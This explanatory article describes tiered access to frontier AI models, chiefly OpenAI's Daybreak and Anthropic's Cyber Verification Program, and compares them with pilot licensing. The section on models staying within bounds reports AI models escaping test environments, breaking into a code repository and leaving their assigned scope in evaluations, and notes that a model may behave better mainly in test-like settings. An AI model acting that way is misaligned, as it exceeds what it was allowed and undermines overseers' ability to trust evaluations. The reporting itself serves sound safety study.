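# Tiered access to capable AI models and the analogy with licensing pilots and surgeons

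## What it means to give different users different access

Tiered access means giving different classes of users different capabilities from an AI model, or the same capabilities on different conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for people who defend computer systems. Some writers want to go further and grade access to frontier models, the most capable of their time, roughly as regulators grade pilots and hospitals grade surgeons.

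OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses a pair of examples to show how GPT‑5.5 responds to users with different access. The user asks about a serious flaw in React, a popular kit for building websites. The flaw became public in December 2025 and lets an outsider run code on somebody else's server. The user wants a proof of concept, meaning a small working attack that demonstrates the flaw. An ordinary account gets a warning about cybersecurity risk, or a refusal with harmless substitutes, such as a script that checks which version of the software a server runs. An account that OpenAI has approved for security work gets the attack code, a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on and a page of instructions.

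The user then asks to test the attack on a live address, and this time the approved account is refused too. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a version that OpenAI reserves for a smaller group, complies. It builds the tool, breaks into a test service and returns details of the operating system. OpenAI chose these prompts to make its access levels look distinct, so they are poor evidence of how often real users reach the limits of their level.

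### Capability and access are separate decisions

OpenAI trained the last user's model, this first GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat the standard model on every security test. The answer depended on who was asking, since ability was much the same at all three levels.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a three-tier scheme that regulators would administer. Toh and Jain complain that debates about releasing AI conflate two decisions, namely how much a model should be able to do at all, and who may use a particular ability and under which conditions. A developer can make these decisions separately. It can limit a model's abilities and release it to everybody, or build the strongest model it can and restrict access to it. When OpenAI widened its security programme in April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools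 to verified users* (2026) described a move from the first approach towards the second, with less emphasis on restricting what models do and more on verifying who uses them. The distinction also helps sort objections. Someone who thinks a capability is too dangerous for anybody to have is objecting to the first decision, so better vetting of users won't satisfy them.

The usual reason for rationing a capability instead of removing it is dual use, meaning that the same ability serves protective and harmful ends. Finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so a model that cannot help attackers cannot help defenders much either. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) concludes from this that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and the level of access. OpenAI is arguing for its own product, though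 the dual-use premise is hard to dispute in cybersecurity.

### Hosted models and open weights

Tiered access requires a way to control who can use the model, and whether one exists depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Users send it requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model.

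The difference between a hosted model and a downloaded copy matters because only some of a model's safeguards are in its weights. The developer puts those there by training the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and account monitoring. A person who downloads the weights avoids these outside safeguards and can retrain the model to weaken its refusals. The developer also loses the means to correct a mistake. Toh and Jain list measures that a developer can apply to a hosted model but not to a downloaded copy, including limiting the rate of use, revoking access and updating the safeguards.

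Even open weights do not give everyone equal access. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which includes the money, equipment and skill needed to use it. They calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines took at least eight specialised Nvidia chips, even in compressed form. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips alone cost about $200,000, before servers. Renting computing power is often easier, and some smaller models run on a personal computer, but open release still creates unplanned tiers of access based on budget and technical skill.

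### Where the idea comes from

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT‑2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing text, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Between releases, the company studied possible misuse, on its own and with outside partners. Researchers disagreed about whether the caution made sense, but the staged release disproved the assumption that a developer must either publish a model or withhold it.

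Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, later put the options in order. Her gradient has six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, usually through a simple web interface
- access through a cloud service or API, which allows more research and sometimes some adaptation
- downloadable, where users get the model but perhaps not the training data
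- fully open, with every component public.

Releasing a system more openly makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study, but harder for the developer to control what happens with it. More closed release concentrates power in the few organisations able to build such systems. Solaiman found that large companies had tended towards closed release since GPT‑2, especially for their more powerful language models.

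Most of the gradient concerns what a developer releases. Users get different access through what Solaiman calls gating, or selecting who gets in, which a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. She considers gating useful but imperfect, since users can share passwords or screens, and least reliable for downloads, because recipients can pass the files on. Leaks can also disrupt a staged release. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

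*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues for controlling directly how people use a model. In his view, a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use, and withholding parts of the file is a clumsy way to govern the tool. He argues that no amount of "how to" knowledge lets a user do the beneficial things and nothing else. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, so users either got no text or found replacement code online and could use the whole model. GPT‑2 fails as an example of structured access for a similar reason. The smaller versions were worse at everything, harmful or not, and OpenAI had no control over what people did to them after download.

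Structured access lets people use a model in some ways and not others, without giving them a copy of it. Shevlane divides the necessary controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the system, for what purposes, and how. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, to keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, the developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want the model for that purpose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls. Use controls are worth little without these, so he thinks hosted models suit structured access far better than local copies do.

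Shevlane's main example is GPT‑3, which OpenAI offered from 2020 through an API to approved users. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged a middle group case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could monitor for violations and revoke access. Much of this distinguished between uses more than between users, but Shevlane mentions in passing that a developer "could offer tiered access for different types of actors", which describes the programmes of 2026 quite well.

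He also addresses the obvious complaint that this leaves AI companies deciding who gets what. He replies, in part, that publishing a model lets each person use it as they like but gives nobody a say over how others use it. If the aim is to share that say more widely, governments or independent bodies would have to set the rules of access. This is a fair point about open release, but it does not defend structured access as companies mostly practise it, with the developer writing the rules.

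### What a tier can change

A developer can give some users more access than others by varying the model, the safeguards around it, the amount of use allowed, the tools, the degree of monitoring and the date access begins.

The first two are easy to confuse, but figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) help to distinguish them. Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme, has had two levels since August 2026. Blue gives approved users the general model, then GPT‑5.6 Sol, without the outer layer of filters. Red gives them a different model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, with extra training for security work. OpenAI measured how often each setup would respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. Sol with its normal filters completed 1.5% of them, Sol under Blue 2.0%, and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber 95.0%.

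Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, because the model's training still led it to refuse. The test is internal to OpenAI and covers the riskiest kind of work, so it shouldn't be used to judge Blue, which OpenAI intends for more ordinary defence. The restricted model, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, also isn't better at everything. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because it sometimes wrote thinner reports.

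The next generation of models showed the same pattern. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while the general model, GPT-6 Astra, refused all of them under Blue. The restricted model also seems to be more capable, since it scored 40.3% on a separate test of probing websites for weaknesses, compared with Astra's 32%. If so, users who are given access to it get greater capability as well as fewer refusals.

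Limits on the amount of use are older and simpler. Shevlane notes that a cap on queries also makes it harder to steal a model by training a copy on its answers. Access to tools matters more now that models take actions as well as answer questions. An API may let users only ask questions, or it may also let them fine-tune the model, training it further on their own data. A model that writes code may be allowed to run it freely or only after a check. OpenAI urges Daybreak customers to use a mode in which a reviewer program examines risky actions before they happen, but does not require it.

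Monitoring often increases as other restrictions loosen. OpenAI has agreed to keep no record of some business customers' requests, but it warned in April that it might limit this arrangement for users of its more permissive models. From September 2026 it also required individuals in Daybreak to protect their accounts with hardware security keys. A user who moves up a tier therefore meets fewer refusals but gives up some privacy and convenience.

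### Price tiers, risk tiers and early access

Most people know access tiers from subscriptions. These are price tiers, where users pay more for a better model or a higher limit. Users can't move up a risk tier just by paying. They must show something about themselves or accept conditions.

A single product can restrict access by both price and authorisation. C5N's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6 Cyber, una inteligencia artificial capaz de hallar fallas críticas* lists GPT‑6 Cyber at $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $100 per million of output, but only authorised users can buy it. Being able to pay therefore doesn't guarantee access, and a small charity's security volunteer might qualify but be unable to afford the model. OpenAI has tried to ease the cost problem with credits for defenders, advertising $1 billion of them on its *Daybreak* page.

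Charging for access can slightly reduce the risk of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues observe that high costs may put off malicious users who need a lot of output, but they add that the same costs shut out legitimate users and that criminals can exploit free credits. Payment is evidence that a user has money, but of little else. Developers' motives can also be mixed. Shevlane says that commercial considerations, as well as fear of misuse, partly explained the controls on GPT‑3. An outsider may not be able to tell which of these motives determined a tier's boundary.

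Risk tiers also differ from staged release, although the two can look identical on launch day. In a staged release, some people get a model first, and everyone else gets it when the developer is ready. GPT‑2 was released this way, and so at first was GPT‑5.6 Sol, which went to only 20 government-approved partners in June 2026, according to the news site The Next Web. With a lasting tier, users have to qualify for access, however long they wait. OpenAI's September 2026 plan for Astra combined the two. The model was to become generally available, while its most advanced security abilities would go to a group of testers and then to approved defenders under Blue. A lasting tier needs a reason why one person should have access that another is denied, whereas a rough justification is enough for a staged release because everyone gets access eventually.

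The comparison with pilots and surgeons seems to offer two reasons for giving different users different access. A pilot has passed tests of skill, and is also a known person who can lose a licence for flying recklessly. A user may meet only one of these conditions. A gifted anonymous hacker has the skill but can't be held to account, whereas a registered company can be held to account even if its security team is clumsy. OpenAI's published controls for Daybreak focus more on accountability. They consist of identity checks, account security, monitoring, approved uses and legal attestations, none of which tests competence. Perhaps neither reason is good enough, and a capability should go to everyone or to no one depending on how dangerous it is.

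## Access programmes now in operation

The entry requirements of existing programmes show how much developers rely on users' skill and how much on accountability. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar arrangements. Each has a lower tier for defensive work, which individuals can join, and at least one higher tier for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, known as penetration testing or red teaming. Both companies built their programmes in under a year and changed the rules several times while doing so.

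### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI began a pilot in February, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company had just released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a programming model. A request to find vulnerabilities in code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an intruder, so restrictions meant to stop intruders had also hindered owners. OpenAI therefore proposed to check the person as well as the request. Trusted users would face fewer blocks, and researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited trusted users from using the model to steal data, create malware or test systems without authorisation.

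In April OpenAI added GPT‑5.4‑Cyber for approved users. According to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*, the company wanted access to be as broad as possible without being open to everyone, and planned to adjust its safeguards as people tried to break them. By May, according to True Tech's *OpenAI launches AI-powered Daybreak cyber defense platform*, there were three levels: standard GPT‑5.5, the same model with Trusted Access for verified defensive work, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for authorised red teaming and penetration testing. The React example uses these levels.

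The first version of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber differed from the general model mainly in refusing fewer requests. The full version, which OpenAI released to verified defenders in June, was also better at security work. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 25.95% for the general model.

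Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber had completed only 57.3% of requests on OpenAI's internal test of advanced requests, so even people who had passed OpenAI's strictest vetting could expect it to refuse roughly two in five such requests. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber later reached 95.0% on the same test.

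In one of OpenAI's August examples, a user asks for a Mac program that gets past the prompts of Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber refuses and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber complies. A red team may need such a tool on a machine it has permission to attack, but a thief could use it to get into someone's accounts. In February OpenAI had named stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request that its models learn to refuse. By August it was willing to supply a closely related tool to organisations it had vetted.

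Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red date from that August announcement, and GPT‑6 Cyber followed on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that selected Red customers got it first and the others would get it over the following weeks, while GPT‑5.6 Cyber became available to every Red customer immediately. At the end of November OpenAI still required a separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber, so Red in practice had two levels of access. The company's help page at that time set out access as follows.

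| Model | Standard account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.5, GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT‑6.2 Astra and Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

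The second row matters most to ordinary defenders. Blue approval does not change how GPT‑6 Astra or any of the 6.1 and 6.2 models respond, so a Blue user who gets a refusal from one of them has to switch to a different model. However, if the user's employer also holds Red approval, Blue access can reduce refusals on Astra and the 6.1 models. In November OpenAI said it was working on extending this to other Blue customers. Until it does, each stronger general model makes Blue less useful. Some researchers have complained about Blue's limits, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

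### What OpenAI asks of applicants

An individual can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires the applicant to be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by text message or email. The applicant must then register at least two ways of signing in, including a physical security key, a small device that plugs into or taps against a computer. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. The applicant must then pass an identity check, but passing doesn't guarantee approval.

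Most of these steps make it harder for a criminal to steal a verified account or for its owner to lend it out. None of them tests competence. OpenAI may still weigh competence at its discretion, since it considers the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but it publishes no standard for judging that ability.

To keep access, users must continue to meet the conditions for getting it. OpenAI can withdraw approval from a user who disables the security setting or removes the last qualifying key, and that user must verify their identity again before reapplying. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Daybreak isn't available in some regions. A fault in OpenAI's verification process also led it to remove some individuals from Blue by mistake. OpenAI apologised and asked them to reapply, but did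 not promise to restore their access.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. The organisation completes an intake form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, asks it to prove its identity as a business. OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks, and decides on Blue and Red separately. A Red customer must make its staff log in through a single company system. By default, API requests to GPT‑6 Cyber must come from network addresses that OpenAI has approved in advance.

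After OpenAI approves an organisation for Daybreak, an administrator must still turn it on for particular staff or a particular project. Staff who use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, through a ChatGPT login must also switch it on themselves before making a request. OpenAI therefore vets the organisation but lets it decide which employees get the capability.

### Whether the model stays within bounds

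Vetting users makes misuse of a model less likely, but it does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest user. That is a real possibility with systems that act on their own for hours. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's 5.6 models escaped from test environments and broke into part of a large online repository of AI code. The behaviour of restricted models therefore needs testing too.

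According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, GPT‑6 Cyber went outside its limits in 0.07% of the runs that OpenAI graded (about one in 1,400), compared with 5.51% for GPT‑5.6 Cyber (about one in 18). OpenAI tested both models without the safety instructions it gives them in normal use, so the difference reflects what each model learned in training, and the rate in normal use could be lower. A rate of 0.07% also implies a test of at least about 1,300 runs, since even one failure in a smaller test would give a higher rate.

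noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a related test, a "honeypot" version of ExploitGym that OpenAI built after the summer's break-in. The model gets a difficult or impossible task, and the test records whether it goes outside its assigned scope to find a solution. GPT‑5.6 Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its production safeguards and GPT‑6 Astra in none. The gap between 48.2% and 5.51% for models of the same generation suggests that the result depends heavily on how strongly the test tempts the model to stray, though the two figures are for different variants of GPT‑5.6.

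There are reasons to be careful with the 0.07% rate. The Vanguard USA reports that the training of GPT‑6 Cyber included a simulation of the summer incident, so the model may have learned to behave better in situations that resemble the test than in general. The rate also counts harmless slips and serious break-ins equally, and the figures come from OpenAI itself. Still, an eightyfold drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and if it holds in real use, it greatly reduces a risk that checking customers cannot address.

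### Anthropic's Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April under Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. It added about 150 more in June, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. All had to meet security requirements, but Anthropic chose them based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

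Anthropic chose a water company's software supplier because of what depended on its code, which is a different reason for unequal access from expertise or accountability. The supplier's engineers might have been no better than anyone else's. This criterion suits a short head start, when the aim is to repair the most important systems before attackers get similar tools. It works less well as a permanent rule, and Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such capabilities.

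To reach more people, Anthropic divided one model into two products. It made Claude Fable 5 generally available with dual-use security work blocked, and offered Claude Mythos 5 to approved organisations. The next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, worked the same way. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, an account of his own application, describes the two models as identical except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards. Users of either model therefore have the same underlying capability available, and the safeguards determine how much of it they can use. OpenAI's specialised models, by contrast, have had additional training.

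Anthropic added another form of access on 21 August. Its post *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that access is riskiest when users can instruct the model directly. In Claude Security, a product for business customers, Mythos scans the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers never write prompts for Mythos, so they can't ask it for an attack. Outside companies were to build Mythos into their own security products in the same way. This approach reaches defenders whom no vetting process could assess one by one, but it limits them to the tasks the product's designers had in mind.

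The current programme began on 6 October. Until then, Anthropic ran Glasswing alongside a separate Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the company was combining the two as a three-tier Cyber Verification Program and that existing Glasswing members would move into the highest tier. Every tier includes the Mythos models. The latest Mythos model starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, well under half the reported price of GPT‑6 Cyber.

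### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

The table gives the rules as of early December 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. MFA (multi-factor authentication) requires something besides a password to sign in. An API key is a code that lets a program use the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, detecting attacks, confirming and ranking flaws | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, building attack tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
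| Eligible applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only: testing firms, in-house and government red teams | Organisations only, with authority to test such systems |
| Evidence | Identity or business verification and a description of the work | Depends on the applicant: for example accreditation, credit for finding a flaw, a test report, or staff certificates such as OSCP, GPEN or CREST Registered Tester | Proof of authority to test these systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks; review together with the US government |
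| User limit | None by default; individual access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls | MFA and API keys replaced every seven days; from 15 December, phishing-resistant MFA and no long-lived keys | Phishing-resistant MFA, keys replaced every seven days, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
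| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at times of high demand | None |
| Banned in every tier | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

Only the upper tiers require anything like proof of skill. In October, Anthropic described eligible individuals as researchers with a record of discovering vulnerabilities, in an announcement that NEX Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* reprints in Spanish. By December, the listed requirements for Defense Access were an identity document, perhaps a live selfie, a description of the applicant's work and acceptance of the terms. A reviewer may still look for such a record, but the rules don't define what would count as one.

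An in-house team applying for Red Team Access can submit qualifications in attacking systems (OSCP, GPEN or CREST Registered Tester), public evidence of its work, or a redacted internal test report. The company must also prove that it runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current audit certificate or a scheme, at least a year old, that pays people who report flaws. A specialist testing firm can qualify with a single item in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

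Anthropic relies on applicants to attest that they meet many of the security controls, such as doing background checks and limiting outgoing traffic. Its software can enforce some of the other rules, such as the ban on old keys. Anthropic also limits the number of users, including administrators. If an organisation using the API goes over the limit, all of its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down.

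The ban on activity with a stated malicious intent is the weakest of the protections Anthropic applies everywhere, because few attackers state such an intent and those who do are unlikely to be the most dangerous. The other bans cover the act itself, so they don't depend on what the user admits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that filters still block some actions in real time even for Red Team users, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems.

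### What Anthropic's filter test measured

Anthropic tested the tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation under realistic constraints. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each tier's safeguards, for 50 trials per setting. In the results reported by Help Net Security, the filters stopped all 50 trials run without approved access at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

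With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). With Red Team Access it succeeded in 34 of 50 trials, or 68%, so the safeguards at that level did not measurably reduce its success rate on these tasks. (Anthropic presumably ran more than 50 trials without safeguards, since 67.6% of 50 is 33.8.) ETV Bharat treats the result without safeguards as the one for Specialized Access.

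The test is good evidence that the filters distinguish between tiers, because the same model went from complete failure to its full ability when Anthropic changed the settings around it. Almost all of the difference on this benchmark lies between Defense and Red Team Access, so the most important decision to get right is whether to admit an organisation to Red Team. Once an organisation is admitted, the filters no longer block an ordinary multistage attack.

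Other conclusions need more caution. Ten challenges are few, and five attempts at the same challenge are likely to go similarly, so the four successes under Defense Access could all come from one scenario that the filters handled badly. Even if all 50 trials had been independent, seeing no successes would be compatible with the filters failing up to about 6% of the time. A trial that was "stopped at some point" may also have made some progress first, and a Defense user might keep whatever the model produced before the block. Help Net Security mentions no attempt to disguise the tasks, as a determined attacker would, for instance by splitting an attack into innocent-looking requests.

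The benchmark doesn't measure whether the filters let legitimate work through. A filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score for accounts without access but would be useless to a defender. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get refusals for work their tier allows, but doesn't say how often.

The test also involved no users, so it can't show whether the identity checks keep out impostors, whether an approved company's employee might misuse the tool, or how easily a thief could take over an account. Those risks depend on Anthropic's vetting and on what happens after approval, including the usage records that Anthropic requires most members to let it keep. A criminal who obtained Red Team Access would have the full capability even if the filter worked perfectly.

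### Biology and Google's first release

Security has the most developed programmes, but Anthropic and OpenAI also restrict work in biology, because a model that can help with research on diseases might also help to make weapons from them. Liu notes that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it announced a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the one for security. Anthropic cites both security and biology as reasons for limiting Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. OpenAI restricts access to GPT‑Rosalind, its model for biological research.

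Approval in cybersecurity doesn't carry over to biology, or vice versa. A penetration tester in Anthropic's highest security tier meets the same biology safeguards as everyone else. Anthropic thus trusts users for a particular kind of work rather than in general, which seems sensible because a tester's application doesn't cover handling pathogens.

Google also restricted the first release of its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. Such a restriction could be the first step of a staged release or the start of a lasting tier.

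### A small firm applies

A hypothetical company of eight penetration testers has been in business for two years. Its clients are mostly local firms, and two of its staff hold the OSCP certificate. It cannot use the short route for testing firms because it has never been publicly credited with finding a flaw and belongs to no accreditation scheme.

Anthropic has a longer route for such applicants. The firm must show that its business registration is at least a year old, that it advertises its testing services publicly and that at least two of its testers hold certificates in offensive security. To show that it does this work, it must also provide a redacted statement of work or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers documents it can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

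An administrator of the firm's account submits one application for the whole company, with a photo ID and the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm needs the right type of account, because a small-team subscription qualifies only for Defense Access. The firm then attests that it meets the Red Team security controls. For eight people who work on their own laptops and have never had background checks, meeting them may take more time and money than the paperwork.

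The firm can't correct the application after sending it. If it qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits for a decision on Red Team Access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. A Red Team Access decision should take two weeks, but in December it was taking longer because of demand. If Anthropic says no, the firm can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

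Once Anthropic approves the application, the firm's administrator sets up a separate workspace, adds the testers named in the application, turns off ordinary API keys and switches on access. The firm may then use Mythos to attack its own systems. Work for clients needs a second approval, which is meant to take about a week. For this, the firm registers its testing as a "managed service", in which only its own staff operate the model and the client receives a finished report that those staff have reviewed. The firm must also explain how the service runs, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. A firm that uses the model for clients without this approval can be removed from the programme.

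At OpenAI the same firm would complete the intake form, verify its business through Persona and ask for Red. It might then be unsure what it was allowed to do. Daybreak allows tests on other people's systems with their explicit authorisation, but OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from the permitted internal work, and such services are the firm's whole business. For services to customers, OpenAI points to its Daybreak Partner Program, through which it helps companies build and launch products with its models, including the necessary safeguards.

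Under Anthropic's programme, the firm's two OSCP holders qualify it for all eight testers. The other six must be on the team named in the application and meet the security requirements, including background checks, but they don't need their own certificates.

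## How aviation grades pilots, aircraft and operators

Every required pilot on an aircraft must hold their own certificate, the American term for a pilot's licence, so an airline can't let a few qualified staff cover for the rest, as a testing firm can under Anthropic's programme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates, and eCFR's *Part 61—Certification*, the government's online text of the pilot rules, gives the conditions. The certificate sets the general level of a pilot's privileges, and ratings added to it specify the kinds of aircraft and flying it covers.

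### From first solo to airline captain

A student who wants to become an airline captain might start by learning on a small single-engine aeroplane. eCFR's *§ 61.87 Solo requirements for student pilots* requires her instructor to test her on the flying rules, the airspace around the airport and the limits of the model she will fly, then go through every wrong answer with her. The instructor must also train her in 15 groups of manoeuvres, including recovery from stalls and approaches with a simulated engine failure. The rule sets no minimum hours for a first solo in an aeroplane, so she can fly alone once she has met these requirements and her instructor judges her safe.

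An instructor's signature in a student pilot's logbook lets her fly alone in one make and model of aircraft, and an instructor must renew it every 90 days. Flying alone at night takes more training and another signature. eCFR's *§ 61.89 General limitations* also bars her from carrying passengers or flying for pay. She can therefore practise being in command while her mistakes put few other people at risk.

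Later steps require a minimum number of flight hours. eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* requires 40 hours for the private certificate, including three hours of training at night and a solo trip of at least 150 nautical miles with landings at three places. Angle of Attack's *§ 61.159 — Aeronautical Experience*, a flight-training company's copy of the rule, lists a minimum of 1,500 hours for the airline transport certificate. In the table, "cross-country" means flying to another place, usually more than 50 nautical miles away. In a practical test, the applicant answers an examiner's questions and demonstrates manoeuvres in an aircraft or simulator.

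| Step | Minimum experience | Tests | New privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo endorsement | No set hours | Instructor's knowledge test and judgement of proficiency | Fly alone in one model |
| Private certificate | 40 hours, including 20 with an instructor and 10 solo | Knowledge and practical tests | Carry passengers, but not for pay |
| Instrument rating | 50 cross-country hours in command; 40 hours on instruments, 15 of them with an instructor | Knowledge and practical tests | Fly in cloud and poor visibility |
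| Commercial certificate | 250 hours, including 100 in command | Knowledge and practical tests | Fly for pay |
| Airline transport certificate | 1,500 hours, including 500 cross-country, 100 at night and 75 on instruments | Approved course, then knowledge and practical tests | Serve as an airline pilot |

The licensing steps limit a pilot's responsibility for other people as well as the difficulty of her flying. A private pilot may take friends along and split the fuel bill if she pays at least her own share. A commercial pilot without an instrument rating may not carry paying passengers at night or on trips of more than 50 nautical miles.

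Before the airline transport test, applicants take a course of 30 hours in a classroom and 10 in a simulator, where they practise stalls, flying in bad weather and recovering from unusual positions. An applicant for the full certificate must be at least 23 and "of good moral character". The commercial certificate has no such character requirement. Our student would then join an airline as a first officer, the second in command. The airline rules generally require another 1,000 hours of airline flying before she can be a captain.

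### Specific, perishable and revocable

Even a pilot with an airline transport certificate needs a type rating to command a large aircraft or any jet. Each rating covers one type of aircraft and involves training and a practical test at airline standard. A pilot who takes the whole test in a simulator and has little relevant experience gets a restricted rating. She can remove the restriction by flying 25 hours in the real aircraft, doing the captain's job while a fully qualified captain watches.

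Smaller aircraft can also require extra training. An instructor must sign off a pilot before she commands an aeroplane with an engine of more than 200 horsepower, or one with a tailwheel, which is harder to control on the ground. The rules are stricter for the Robinson R-22, a two-seat helicopter, and the larger R-44. A pilot can command an R-22 if she has 200 hours in helicopters, including 50 in that model. With less experience, she needs at least 10 hours of training in the R-22 and an instructor's approval, followed by a yearly review until she reaches those totals. The training covers hazards such as letting the rotor turn too slowly. The R-22 is among the smallest helicopters in common use, so the extra requirements reflect the particular hazards of flying it rather than its size or power.

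Pilot certificates have no expiry date, but the right to use them lapses quickly. According to eCFR, a pilot needs the following to stay in command:

- a flight review within the past 24 months, with at least an hour in the air and an hour on the ground with an instructor
- three takeoffs and three landings within the past 90 days to carry passengers, in the same category and class of aircraft and, where the aircraft needs a type rating, the same type
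- the same number again at night to carry passengers at night
- six instrument approaches within the past six months, along with holding and navigation tasks, to fly in cloud.

A pilot whose instrument practice has been out of date for more than six months must pass a proficiency check. Airline captains come under separate rules, which also require recent experience and regular checks. The instructor chooses most of the manoeuvres in a flight review, so it is less demanding than it may sound.

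Medical certificates expire too. An airline captain needs a first-class certificate, which lasts 12 months if the pilot was under 40 at the examination and six months otherwise. A private pilot can use a third-class certificate, which lasts five years for the younger group and two years for the older. Many private pilots can instead fly with a driving licence, a medical examination every four years and a course every two years, if they stay within limits on weight, passengers, height and speed. Even with a valid medical certificate, a pilot may not fly with a condition that she knows would disqualify her.

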